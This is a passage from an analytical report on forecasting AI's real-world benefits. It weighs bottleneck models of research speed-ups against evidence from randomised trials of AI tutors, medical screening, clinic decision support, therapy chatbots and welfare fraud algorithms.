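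The wait for results will be harder to shorten. The Peruvian laptop trial lasted ten years because its researchers wanted to know how pupils fared over that period. AI Futures suggests that future systems might learn about society from the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT each day. Those conversations could reveal problems early, but they have no control group, so by themselves they cannot show whether users are better off.

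### Doing research

Unlike earlier technologies such as the laptop, AI may be able to invent further fixes. The best evidence comes from mathematics and computer science. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long computers must take to solve a basic logic problem. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal model found the core of the company's method with no human input. A month later OpenAI released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). One of them concerns linear programming, which companies use to plan deliveries and schedules. These results show that AI can do original research in at least some fields.

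Those fields have an unusual advantage, though, because a computer can check a proof. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI systems carry out and write up open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Kapoor and his colleagues plan to repeat the test as models improve. Mathematicians also don't have to grow cells or follow patients. In medicine, AI can do only some of the steps itself, so a forecaster needs to know how much it would speed up the whole process.

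### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose a project has ten one-month steps that must be done one after another. If AI makes five of them instantaneous, the project takes five months instead of ten. As with the software that reads scans, a more capable AI would not shorten it further.

Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s],

where p is the share of the original time that AI affects and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI makes half of the work 10 times faster, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. If it makes that half a million times faster, the speed-up is still just under 2. But if AI makes 90% of the work 10 times faster, the speed-up is 5.3. Beyond a certain point, it matters much more how many steps AI can do than how well it does them.

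### Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, adds money to this picture. In his model a research team with a fixed budget divides it among many tasks, some for people and some for machines. The rate of progress depends on a kind of average of what the team achieves at each task:

rate of progress = constant × (average of r^θ)^(1/θ),

where r is the output at a task and θ (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ is 1, this is an ordinary average, and brilliance at one task makes up for weakness at another. If θ is −1, it is a harmonic mean, in which the weakest tasks count most. Take two tasks with an output of 1 each. If one output becomes infinite, the ordinary average becomes infinite too, but the harmonic mean only rises from 1 to 2.

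About two-thirds of research spending in rich countries goes on people and one-third on everything else. Suppose that machines became infinitely good at everything in that second group. With θ at −1, research would speed up by

(1 ÷ ⅔)² = 1.5² = 2.25 times.

The 1.5 appears twice because the machine tasks no longer take any time and the team can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Even a speed-up of 2.25 is optimistic, because the non-human third includes buildings, electricity and microscopes, which AI cannot replace. If AI handles only half of that third, the speed-up is 1.44.

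Much larger gains are possible if AI also takes over work that people do now. If it takes over a share a of the human tasks and all machine tasks become infinitely productive, then

greatest speed-up = 1 ÷ [⅔ × (1 − a)]².

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster. His formula implies that a field cannot reach that speed until AI has taken over slightly more than half of the tasks humans do in it. Once AI does 80% of those tasks, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that speed. Pure mathematics could speed up enormously because it is almost all thinking, while drug development may speed up only modestly because it involves a lot of experiments.

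These results depend heavily on θ. If it is −0.5 instead of −1, the first row of the table becomes 3.4 times. Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific fields, in which the typical value was about −1. That study measured how results varied with the people on a team, so it may not apply to teams made up mostly of machines. Jones also points out that a computer can now do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly as fast.

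Problems that remain in other fields can limit the benefits of progress in one. A cure for cancer would leave people exposed to heart disease and dementia, so life expectancy would rise much less than progress on cancer alone might suggest. Even so, a modest speed-up in productivity growth would be very valuable. If productivity grows by 1.8% a year, living standards will be about 15 times higher in 150 years, compared with nearly 50 times higher if it grows by 2.6%.

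### Intelligence and physical work

Kording and Marinescu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They divide production into physical work and intelligence, which covers anything a person could do remotely. That could be a large part of the economy, since about 60% of workers could work from home at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic. They treat the two parts as complements, so each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. In a simple version, with both parts equally important,

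output = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ physical work + 1 ÷ intelligence).

If intelligence and physical work both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises output to 1.8, and unlimited intelligence raises it to 2. Raising output further requires more physical work.

Kording and Marinescu use schools as an example. AI could write better lessons, but pupils would still need a teacher and a classroom, and school districts that taught online during the pandemic did significantly worse. If intelligence could readily replace physical work instead of complementing it, output would keep growing as AI improved. They think differing assumptions about this explain much of the disagreement between economists, who mostly expect modest effects, and AI experts who expect explosive growth.

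Kording and Marinescu base this assumption on how easily machines replace workers in manufacturing, which may be a poor guide to invention. They remark that no known recipe makes food dramatically more enjoyable. In other fields, though, new methods have brought large gains. New varieties of wheat and rice produced far more grain from the same land, and the smallpox vaccine eliminated the work of nursing smallpox patients. The benefits of intelligence may therefore level off while people keep using the same method, then jump when someone finds a better one. They allow for this possibility, but their model cannot predict how often it will happen.

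### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei accepts much of the bottleneck argument. He rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days, and he lists five things that limit what intelligence can do or that it needs beside it:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace;
- the need for data, which particle physicists lack however clever they are;
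- intrinsic complexity, which makes some systems nearly impossible to predict far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials;
- physical laws, such as the speed of light.

He answers that most of these limits loosen with time. AI might develop laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve how clinical trials work. He expects intelligence to run into bottlenecks at first and then increasingly find ways round them, except where physical laws prevent it. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum discussion of the essay, thinks even this is too cautious, and asks how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided.

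Amodei's reply is persuasive about the long run, because people have often found ways round such limits, but less so about his own deadline of five to ten years. If AI needs six years to develop a reliable substitute for animal experiments and regulators need three more to accept it, the substitute will contribute almost nothing within the decade. Amodei and Jones disagree mostly about how quickly AI can take over the remaining steps. Amodei expects AI to direct nearly everything biologists do, and if he is right, Jones's formula also allows a tenfold speed-up.

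### "AI as Normal Technology"

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case for comparing AI with earlier technologies. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it as "akin to a separate species". They argue that benefits and risks arise mainly when people put AI to use, so faster progress in the laboratory would not bring equally fast change outside it.

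Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. They also note that the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because letting them learn from crashes would have been unsafe.

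AI Futures argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so no fundamental limit means AI must take decades. It says AI only needs to learn more from less data. That may be right about learning, but people also want proof of safety. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so a company would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show from deaths alone that its cars were safer, however quickly they had learned.

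Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) compared AI's importance to that of the industrial revolution and said that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI that rapidly improves itself. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that developers can also choose to build AI that makes workers more capable instead of replacing them.

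In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks. They now criticise both people who expect AI to cure nearly all diseases, who tend to ignore clinical trials, and people who point to the trials but tend not to ask whether drug testing itself could become faster. Kapoor and colleagues want to take up that question next. Their position is fairly close to that of Amodei, who hopes AI will help speed up testing, although they expect institutions to change more slowly than he does.

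Some critics think that, given these concessions, "normal" is the wrong word. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a forum post, argues that another name would fit better if AI will gradually replace people in much of what they do. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, allows that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but objects that a change can arrive slowly and still be unlike anything before it. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) thinks the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can do, and sees no reason why it couldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing almost any task and train AI on the recordings.

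AI Futures disagrees more fundamentally. It expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become so capable that today's arguments about its limits will no longer apply. Given Narayanan's condition, the two sides could agree about what would follow from such a change but disagree about whether it will happen. A forecaster can make one forecast for a world where AI improves itself rapidly and another for a world where it does not, then weight the two by how likely each seems.

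### Can any evidence refute "AI is different"?

*But AI is Different*, an unsigned post on the newsletter AI Policy Takes, argues that no evidence can count against the claim that AI is different. The post criticizes arguments about AI's dangers, but promises of benefits often take the same form. If someone cites a past case, a believer can say that future AI will be unlike any earlier technology, and if someone points to a bottleneck, that enough intelligence will remove it. Because this AI does not exist yet, the believer can credit it with any ability the argument needs. The post adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so predictions about a system with no precedent deserve very little confidence.

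One commenter, who identifies as an AI agent, replies that this objection applies to both sides. If nobody can predict something without precedent, nobody can be confident that it will behave like laptops or electricity either. Another reply argues that the failure of electricity and television to automate all mental work is weak evidence about AI. Nobody had a plausible account of how those technologies could do it, the reply says, but AI has a clear mechanism.

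This second reply is right about what AI will be able to do, and the mathematical results of 2026 support it. But the record of earlier technologies is much more relevant to whether people will be better off, because patients, schools and governments have changed far less than the machines.

It also helps to divide the claim into its five parts, because evidence can count against each of them:

| Claim | Result that would count against it |
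|---|---|
| AI supplies skilled labour | Clinics without specialists gain no more from AI than clinics that have them |
| AI adapts to each user | Chatbot tutors teach no better than older adaptive software |
| AI spreads through existing networks | The gap in use between rich and poor countries is still widening in 2030 |
| AI makes evaluation cheaper | Trials cost as much as before, and no more of them take place |
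| AI invents further fixes | AI keeps solving mathematical problems, but the number of effective new treatments does not rise |

People who believe AI differs from earlier technologies can make that claim testable by accepting a row of this table and agreeing on a date to check it. If they reject every row and offer no other test, they give a forecaster no reason to depart from the base rate.

### When a difference should change the forecast

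A difference should change the forecast only for outcomes where the obstacle it removes was the one holding people back. Suppose that 20% of similar programmes have worked. Of those that failed, a quarter would have worked if they had had skilled staff, and AI has an even chance of making up for the missing skill. Then

new forecast = 20% + (80% × 25% × 50%) = 30%.

If a lack of skill had caused only one failure in fifty, the same calculation would give 20.8%, and even a perfect AI could raise the forecast only to 21.6%. The calculation counts only failures with a single cause. A programme that lacked both skilled staff and electricity would still fail even if AI supplied the skill.

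The size of the adjustment therefore varies widely between cases. Peru's laptop programme lacked good teaching, so software that can teach might have improved its results. The rural Kenyans who used little electricity probably lacked the money for appliances, and an AI adviser would not have changed that. A more capable system might have calculated Robodebt's debts correctly, but it might also have issued false debts faster.

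Forecasters rarely know exactly what share of failures had a given cause, because most trials measure whether a programme worked, not why. The most useful trials vary one obstacle at a time, as the Tanzanian trial did with school grants and teacher bonuses. Without such evidence, a forecaster should make one forecast with a low share and another with a high one. In the example above, shares of 10% and 40% give forecasts of 24% and 36%.

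## What trials and everyday use of AI have shown

Trials of AI itself can replace some of these guesses. Most are about education. Stanford SCALE's *Impact*, part of a catalogue of research on AI in education, listed 172 randomised trials in December 2026. People mostly quote the largest or most surprising trials, so we cannot estimate a success rate from the famous ones. They do show how big the gains have been and which benefits researchers have yet to measure.

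### AI tutors in schools and universities

For the most recent large trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked the instructors of 55 applied science and mathematics classes to design whatever AI help they thought their students needed. Some built tutors for exam practice, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. A lottery decided which classes got the tools at once and which waited a term. Compared with earlier years, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classes with the tools than in the classes still waiting.

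The estimated gain of 0.26 standard deviations (SD) would be a good result for one term, but the range of uncertainty runs from 0.02 to 0.51 SD. Any estimate below about 0.24 SD would have counted as a null result, so the true gain is probably smaller than 0.26 SD. Among students who answered a survey, 16 said AI had improved the course for every one who said it had made it worse, yet ordinary course evaluations did not rise.

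AI tutors can also match human ones, at least in a one-hour session. In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people, mostly aged 18 to 23, a practice test for the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school. Some then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, some spent it with a human tutor on a video call, and others watched unrelated videos. On a second test, people tutored by AI improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutors did about as well. Gemma 4 31B, a small model that anyone can download, matched the human tutors for seven cents a session, compared with a typical $75 for a human.

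The second test came straight after the tutoring, so nobody knows how much the students remembered a month later. The study also had no group that practised without tutoring, so practice alone might explain part of the gain. Handshake AI, the company behind the study, also paid for it.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared one session of mathematics practice software with and without an AI tutor, among more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Tennessee. A week later, among pupils who had to get three answers in a row right before moving on, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised. That difference was only marginally statistically significant, and there was essentially no difference on similar material they had not practised. The tutor helped pupils recover from mistakes, but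 those who had it got through fewer questions.

In *Putting AI to the Test*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 8,647 primary pupils in rural China to software that used AI to tailor lessons to each child, to similar software without the tailoring, or to other activities. The AI version did not raise achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything but a trivial gain. This suggests that not every adaptive program will work as well as Mindspark did in Delhi. *Interact More, Learn More?*, a smaller trial of an AI tutor in a university marketing course, also found no significant difference in performance.

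The results from Africa are more encouraging. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of 1,763 junior secondary pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in 24 of the 48 classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of each week's mathematics lessons. Their pupils gained 0.258 SD more than those in the other classes (range roughly 0.03 to 0.49). The trial covered 12 schools in one district (Ghahramani, *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*, 2026). Google helped to evaluate its own product, but it registered the trial in advance, and dropout was unrelated to which classes had Gemini, according to the AEA RCT Registry.

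*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports on an earlier, better-known World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria. First-year senior secondary pupils attended up to twelve 90-minute sessions after school in June and July 2024. They worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4, while teachers kept them on task. Pupils who won a place by lottery scored 0.24 SD higher in English than those who did not, and 0.21 SD higher on their school's own English exam, which covered the whole year's work.

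The comparison group had no after-school lessons, so some of the gain may have come from up to 18 extra hours of English. Only 64% of the winners and 50% of the losers took the final test, and the losers who took it may have been unusually keen or able. De Simone and colleagues checked how far this could have distorted the result and still found a benefit. However, leaving out the largest school cut the effect on the overall test from 0.31 to 0.16 SD.

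The most optimistic figure from the Nigerian trial is a projection. De Simone and colleagues estimated that each session attended added 0.031 SD, and multiplied this by two sessions a week for a 36-week school year:

0.031 × 72 ≈ 2.2 SD.

A gain of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 99th percentile. The trial does not show that the 72nd session would help as much as the 12th. In Rajasthan, Mindspark's gains were only about 0.2 standard deviations after 18 months.

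### When pupils work without the AI

A pupil may do better work with AI but learn less from it. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, the trial ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in the autumn of 2023. One group practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, another with a version instructed to protect learning, and a third with only textbooks and notes.

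During practice, the ordinary chatbot raised grades by 48% and the guarded version raised them by 127%. On the exam, which pupils took without either chatbot, those who had used the ordinary one scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The guarded version largely avoided this harm but produced no clear gain. Anyone who had measured only practice grades would have concluded that both chatbots helped pupils learn.

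Unrestricted access to AI has helped students learn in some experiments. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students textbook material to prepare for an exam on which they were paid for good results, and gave some of them an AI tutor as well. The tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who first had to read on their own. In another experiment, by Contractor and Reyes of Middlebury College, students who studied and wrote with AI did better on a later knowledge test, partly because they spent less time writing and more time looking for information. Adults who want to learn may use a chatbot differently from teenagers who want to finish an exercise.

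Teenagers' voluntary use of AI is harder to study because it isn't assigned at random. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 secondary pupils in one Chinese county for up to 30 months, as reported use of AI rose from almost none to about 80%. They compared changes in scores between pupils who took up AI and those who never did. After six months, users' homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Losses on the entrance exams for high school and college were about as large but took two years to appear in full.

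About four in five users finished their homework so quickly and so well that they had probably copied the answers. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little.

The size of the loss is hard to believe. Measured subject by subject, monthly scores fall by about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to take a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 24th percentile. A pupil who copied every assignment might do terribly on an exam about that month's lessons, but the entrance exams cover years of work. Pupils may also have turned to AI because something else had gone wrong. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* gives the example of a parent leaving home, which could itself lower a child's marks, though the researchers doubt that such shocks explain much. The effect is in the same direction as in the Turkish trial, so a forecaster should take the harm seriously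 but assume it is smaller than the estimate.

### AI that helps human tutors

Pupils are less able to copy from an AI if only their tutor can see it. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at a company whose tutors taught mathematics by text chat to 1,013 pupils in the southern United States. For about seven weeks in spring 2024, a randomly chosen half of the tutors had a button that suggested what to write when a pupil made a mistake. Their pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short quiz at the end of a lesson, and 9 points more likely if the tutor had a low rating beforehand. The tool cost about $20 a year per tutor.

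The quiz is a proxy for the standardised end-of-year test that Wang and colleagues had planned to use. Pupils kept switching between tutors with and without the tool, so the researchers could not isolate its effect on test scores. They roughly estimate that a full year of use would raise those scores by 0.024 SD. Most parents would not notice a gain that small, but at $20 per tutor the tool could still be worth buying.

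Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a British trial of 165 pupils in which Google's LearnLM model wrote the replies and a human tutor checked them. Pupils helped by LearnLM solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% for pupils who had only human tutors. The researchers called the trial exploratory, and it is too small to support firm conclusions.

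### Breast screening and Kenyan clinics

The strongest trial of AI in health care is Sweden's MASAI trial, which from 2021 to 2022 randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for routine breast screening to one of two ways of reading their X-rays. In one group, two radiologists read each X-ray, as is normal. In the other, software called Transpara first scored the risk, and most X-rays with low scores went to a single radiologist. The software reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with almost no rise in false alarms.

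The number of cancers found is only a proxy for benefit, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have hurt anyone. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between one screening and the next, and reported the result in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For every 10,000 women, the AI group had 14 more cancers found at screening but only about two fewer in the following two years. The other 12 or so would have been found at a later screening or never caused harm, and it will take many more years to learn how many fall into each category.

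The trial shows that screening with about half the readings is no less safe by this measure. That benefits a health service short of radiologists, even if it saves no extra lives.

Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of likely mistakes. Korom and colleagues (2025), from Penda and OpenAI, studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the tool.

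At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether fewer errors made patients healthier. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, researchers would need about 24,000 patients in each group, more than the whole study had. Clinicians also ignored many of the tool's serious warnings until Penda's managers coached them and tracked their responses. Another clinic chain would have to do this for itself, and OpenAI's plan to equip 1,000 African clinics depends on the same kind of management.

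### Therapy and companionship

Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, has produced some of the largest effects of any AI trial. Heinz and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave half of them the chatbot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points without it. The gap was still there at eight weeks.

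This trial measured the promised benefit itself, feeling less depressed, so it avoids the usual problem with proxies. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, which tends to make any treatment look good. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in when a message looked unsafe. A company with a million users would need a very large staff to do the same, and general chatbots lack Therabot's training on therapy dialogues.

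Most people who talk to AI about their feelings use general chatbots like ChatGPT. In a 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The people who used it most ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended more on the chatbot.

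The trial did not randomly assign how long people spent with the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. It also had no group without ChatGPT. It could therefore show whether voice was better than text, but not whether the average user would have been less lonely without a chatbot, which is what a forecaster would want to know.

### Small businesses and jobs

Otis and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 640 small business owners in Kenya to receive either a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp or an ordinary business guide, then tracked their sales and profits for about five months. On average, the adviser made no difference. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results by about 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

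This trial is one of the better tests of Toyama's theory that technology amplifies what people already have, because the researchers knew before it began which owners were strong performers. The struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems, and following generic advice may have cost them money they could not spare. A report of "no effect" would have hidden both the strong performers' gains and the harm to struggling owners.

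Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) tested whether AI had already changed pay or employment in a richer country, Denmark, by linking surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time. Yet two years after ChatGPT appeared, the study ruled out an effect of more than about 2% on earnings or hours. The saved time may have gone into better work, longer breaks or new tasks such as checking the chatbot's output, but pay records cannot show which.

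American evidence looks more worrying for the young. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, summarise a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to others. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to which firms had adopted AI, so something else, such as weaker demand for new staff after the pandemic, may explain part of it. Other American studies found that the mix of occupations had barely shifted and that wages in exposed industries had not fallen. None of these studies is a trial, and they measure the early years of a technology that has changed a lot since.

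### Hurricanes, cash and welfare fraud

Weather forecasting is a public service in which improvements from AI are easy to prove, because forecasts can be checked within days. According to a preliminary analysis by Brian McNoldy at the University of Miami, Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts of storm positions were off by an average of 165 nautical miles in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. The main American model, which had an unusually bad year, was off by an average of 360. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center could use the new predictions immediately because they already compared several models and were responsible for warning the public.

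More accurate forecasts of storm tracks are a proxy for fewer deaths, though a fairly reliable one where governments know how to evacuate people. Nobody has yet measured how many lives the improvement has saved.

AI has also helped governments find people in need. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Togo used satellite images and mobile phone records to choose poor people for cash payments. Aiken and colleagues (2022) estimated that this method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing by district or region would have. Brookings' *AI for social protection* counts Togo among the successes but also lists child protection systems in Illinois and Los Angeles that officials abandoned because of unreliable data or too many errors.

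Britain's welfare department uses a machine-learning model to flag suspicious requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, its main benefit. The department had a serious problem to solve. Auditors estimated in 2020 that fraudsters had taken between £98 million and £147 million in about 18 months, or roughly £65 million to £98 million a year. As Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports, the model has directly saved less than £5 million in three years. That is at most

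£5 million ÷ 3 ≈ £1.7 million a year,

or under 3% of the original loss. Fraud fell much further, but mostly because of other controls. The department would not say whether the savings had covered the cost of the model.

Unlike Robodebt, the British model leaves decisions to staff, who rejected about 7,000 flagged requests. This protects honest claimants from automatic refusal but not from delay. The model was more likely to flag foreigners, and it flagged people over 35 more often even though those flags were less likely to be right. The department admitted that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it. Its spokesperson still called the model "three times better at identifying fraud risk" but did not say what it was being compared with.

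### How the results compare with the older record

Several of these studies measured both an intermediate result and something closer to the benefit people wanted. The gap between the two looks much like the gap seen with cookstoves and school laptops.

| Use of AI | Intermediate result | Result closer to the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice, Turkey | Practice grades 48% higher | Exam grades 17% lower without AI |
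| Homework with AI, China | Homework scores 18% higher | Monthly exam scores 20% lower; not a trial |
| Suggestions for human tutors, US | 4 points more likely to pass the lesson quiz | About 0.024 SD a year, by a rough estimate |
| Breast screening, Sweden | 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 | No significant fall in cancers between screenings |
| Warnings to clinicians, Kenya | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | No detectable difference in recovery |
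| Chatbots at work, Denmark | About 3% of working time saved | No detectable change in earnings or hours |

The tutoring trials are an exception, because several measured what pupils could do without help and still found gains. The gains of about 0.25 standard deviations in Sierra Leone and Nigeria are roughly four times the average in the English and American school trials. They are also close to what the better learning software achieved before chatbots, which supports forecasting useful progress more than a revolution in schooling. Hardly any of these trials retested pupils months later, so the gains may fade, as the early benefit of the mud stoves did.

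Few of the trials resemble national delivery. In Nigeria, monitors recorded attendance and the state of the internet connection at each session, and teachers could raise problems in a group chat. A ministry running the same scheme in thousands of schools would probably cut the monitors and the group chat. The benefit found in the Swedish trial should shrink less at scale, because the trial took place within the public screening programme, with its usual radiologists. The British fraud model already operates nationally, and its gain is small.

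Studies differ on whether AI helps the worst-off. In Nigeria, pupils with better marks and richer families gained more, apparently because some of the poorest had hardly used a computer before. The same pattern was stronger among the Kenyan business owners. In the American trial, however, the weakest tutors gained most. In a five-month Python course in Taipei, all students had the same AI tutor, and letting AI choose each student's next problem raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. The Hechinger Report notes that beginners and students at less elite schools appeared to benefit more, though all the students had volunteered.

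The results may depend on who has to decide what to do with the AI. The Kenyan owners had to think of a good question and then judge the answer, which is easier for someone who already runs a business well. In Taipei the software picked the next problem, and the American tutors got a few suggested replies when they needed one. Four studies are too few to establish this, but a forecaster can check in advance who would have to make these decisions with any new product.

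### Trials of models that are already out of date

An obvious objection to all this evidence is that it comes from old AI models. Bastani and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 and published the result in 2025, and people still cited it in late 2026 as proof of what AI does to learning. Northcutt and colleagues say they measured only immediate gains because AI improves so fast that a tutor may be obsolete before a study of what students remember is ready.

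The objection is strong where the model's mistakes caused the failure. The ordinary chatbot in Turkey gave correct answers only about half the time, and a newer one would do far better on high school mathematics, but it is less clear that pupils would learn more. A chatbot that is always right gives them better answers to copy, so the harm could grow as the model improves.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of model has mattered less than people expect, at least in teaching. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (Fan, Ke and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies and found no significant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in how much students benefited. Of the seven factors it tested, only the way instructors used AI made a significant difference. Many of the studies were small, and some relied on students' ratings of themselves, so the analysis could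 have missed a real difference between the models. The GRE trial is more convincing because it compared current models directly. Sessions with GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $21 each, and Gemini 3.5 Flash produced similar gains for a twentieth of the price.

The usual reply is that staff, incentives and institutions change much more slowly than models. Brookings offers the example of lifts without operators, which were ready in the 1890s but spread only after New York's operators went on strike in 1946. Pupils still have a reason to copy their homework, whichever model they use, and a clinician in a hurry can still ignore a warning. Suppose that a tool catches 60% of a clinic's serious errors and that clinicians act on half of its warnings. It then prevents

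0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the errors.

A perfect model would raise that to only 50%. If managers persuaded clinicians to act on 90% of the warnings, the old model would prevent 54%.

This reply can be taken too far, because a better model may also change how people behave. Clinicians might act on more warnings if fewer were wrong. In China, the estimated loss from five months of AI use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, which suggests that pupils or teachers were adapting, though the loss was still substantial. An old trial is therefore weak evidence about a tool's accuracy and better evidence about whether people will use it well, but both may change.

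Researchers can also run trials faster. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes small, quick randomised trials in ordinary schools and tests them on Medly, an AI tutor for British science exams. Quick trials will catch a product that does immediate harm, but they cannot show what pupils know two years later, and small trials will miss modest gains.

It may be better to keep one long trial going and replace the model inside it. The GRE study did this on a small scale by adding new AI tutors as companies released them. Clinics could keep the same comparison group and measure of recovery for five years while upgrading the tool every year. If patients did better with each new model, the older models had been limiting their recovery. If recovery stayed flat while the tool's accuracy rose, managers would know to look at staffing, drug supplies or patients' ability to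 pay.

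## How accurate forecasts have been and what forecasters now expect

Forecasters can compare their own estimate with what other people expect. How much weight to give those expectations depends on how accurate similar forecasts have been, and researchers have scored enough old forecasts to give a rough answer. Forecasts of what a technology will be able to do have a different record from forecasts of what it will do for people.

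### Inventions and their effects

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and counted it as accurate if the average rating was at least "Okay". About 45% of the forecasts were accurate by this standard. The share was about 80% in computing and communications, but below about 50% in every other field. The best forecasts included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

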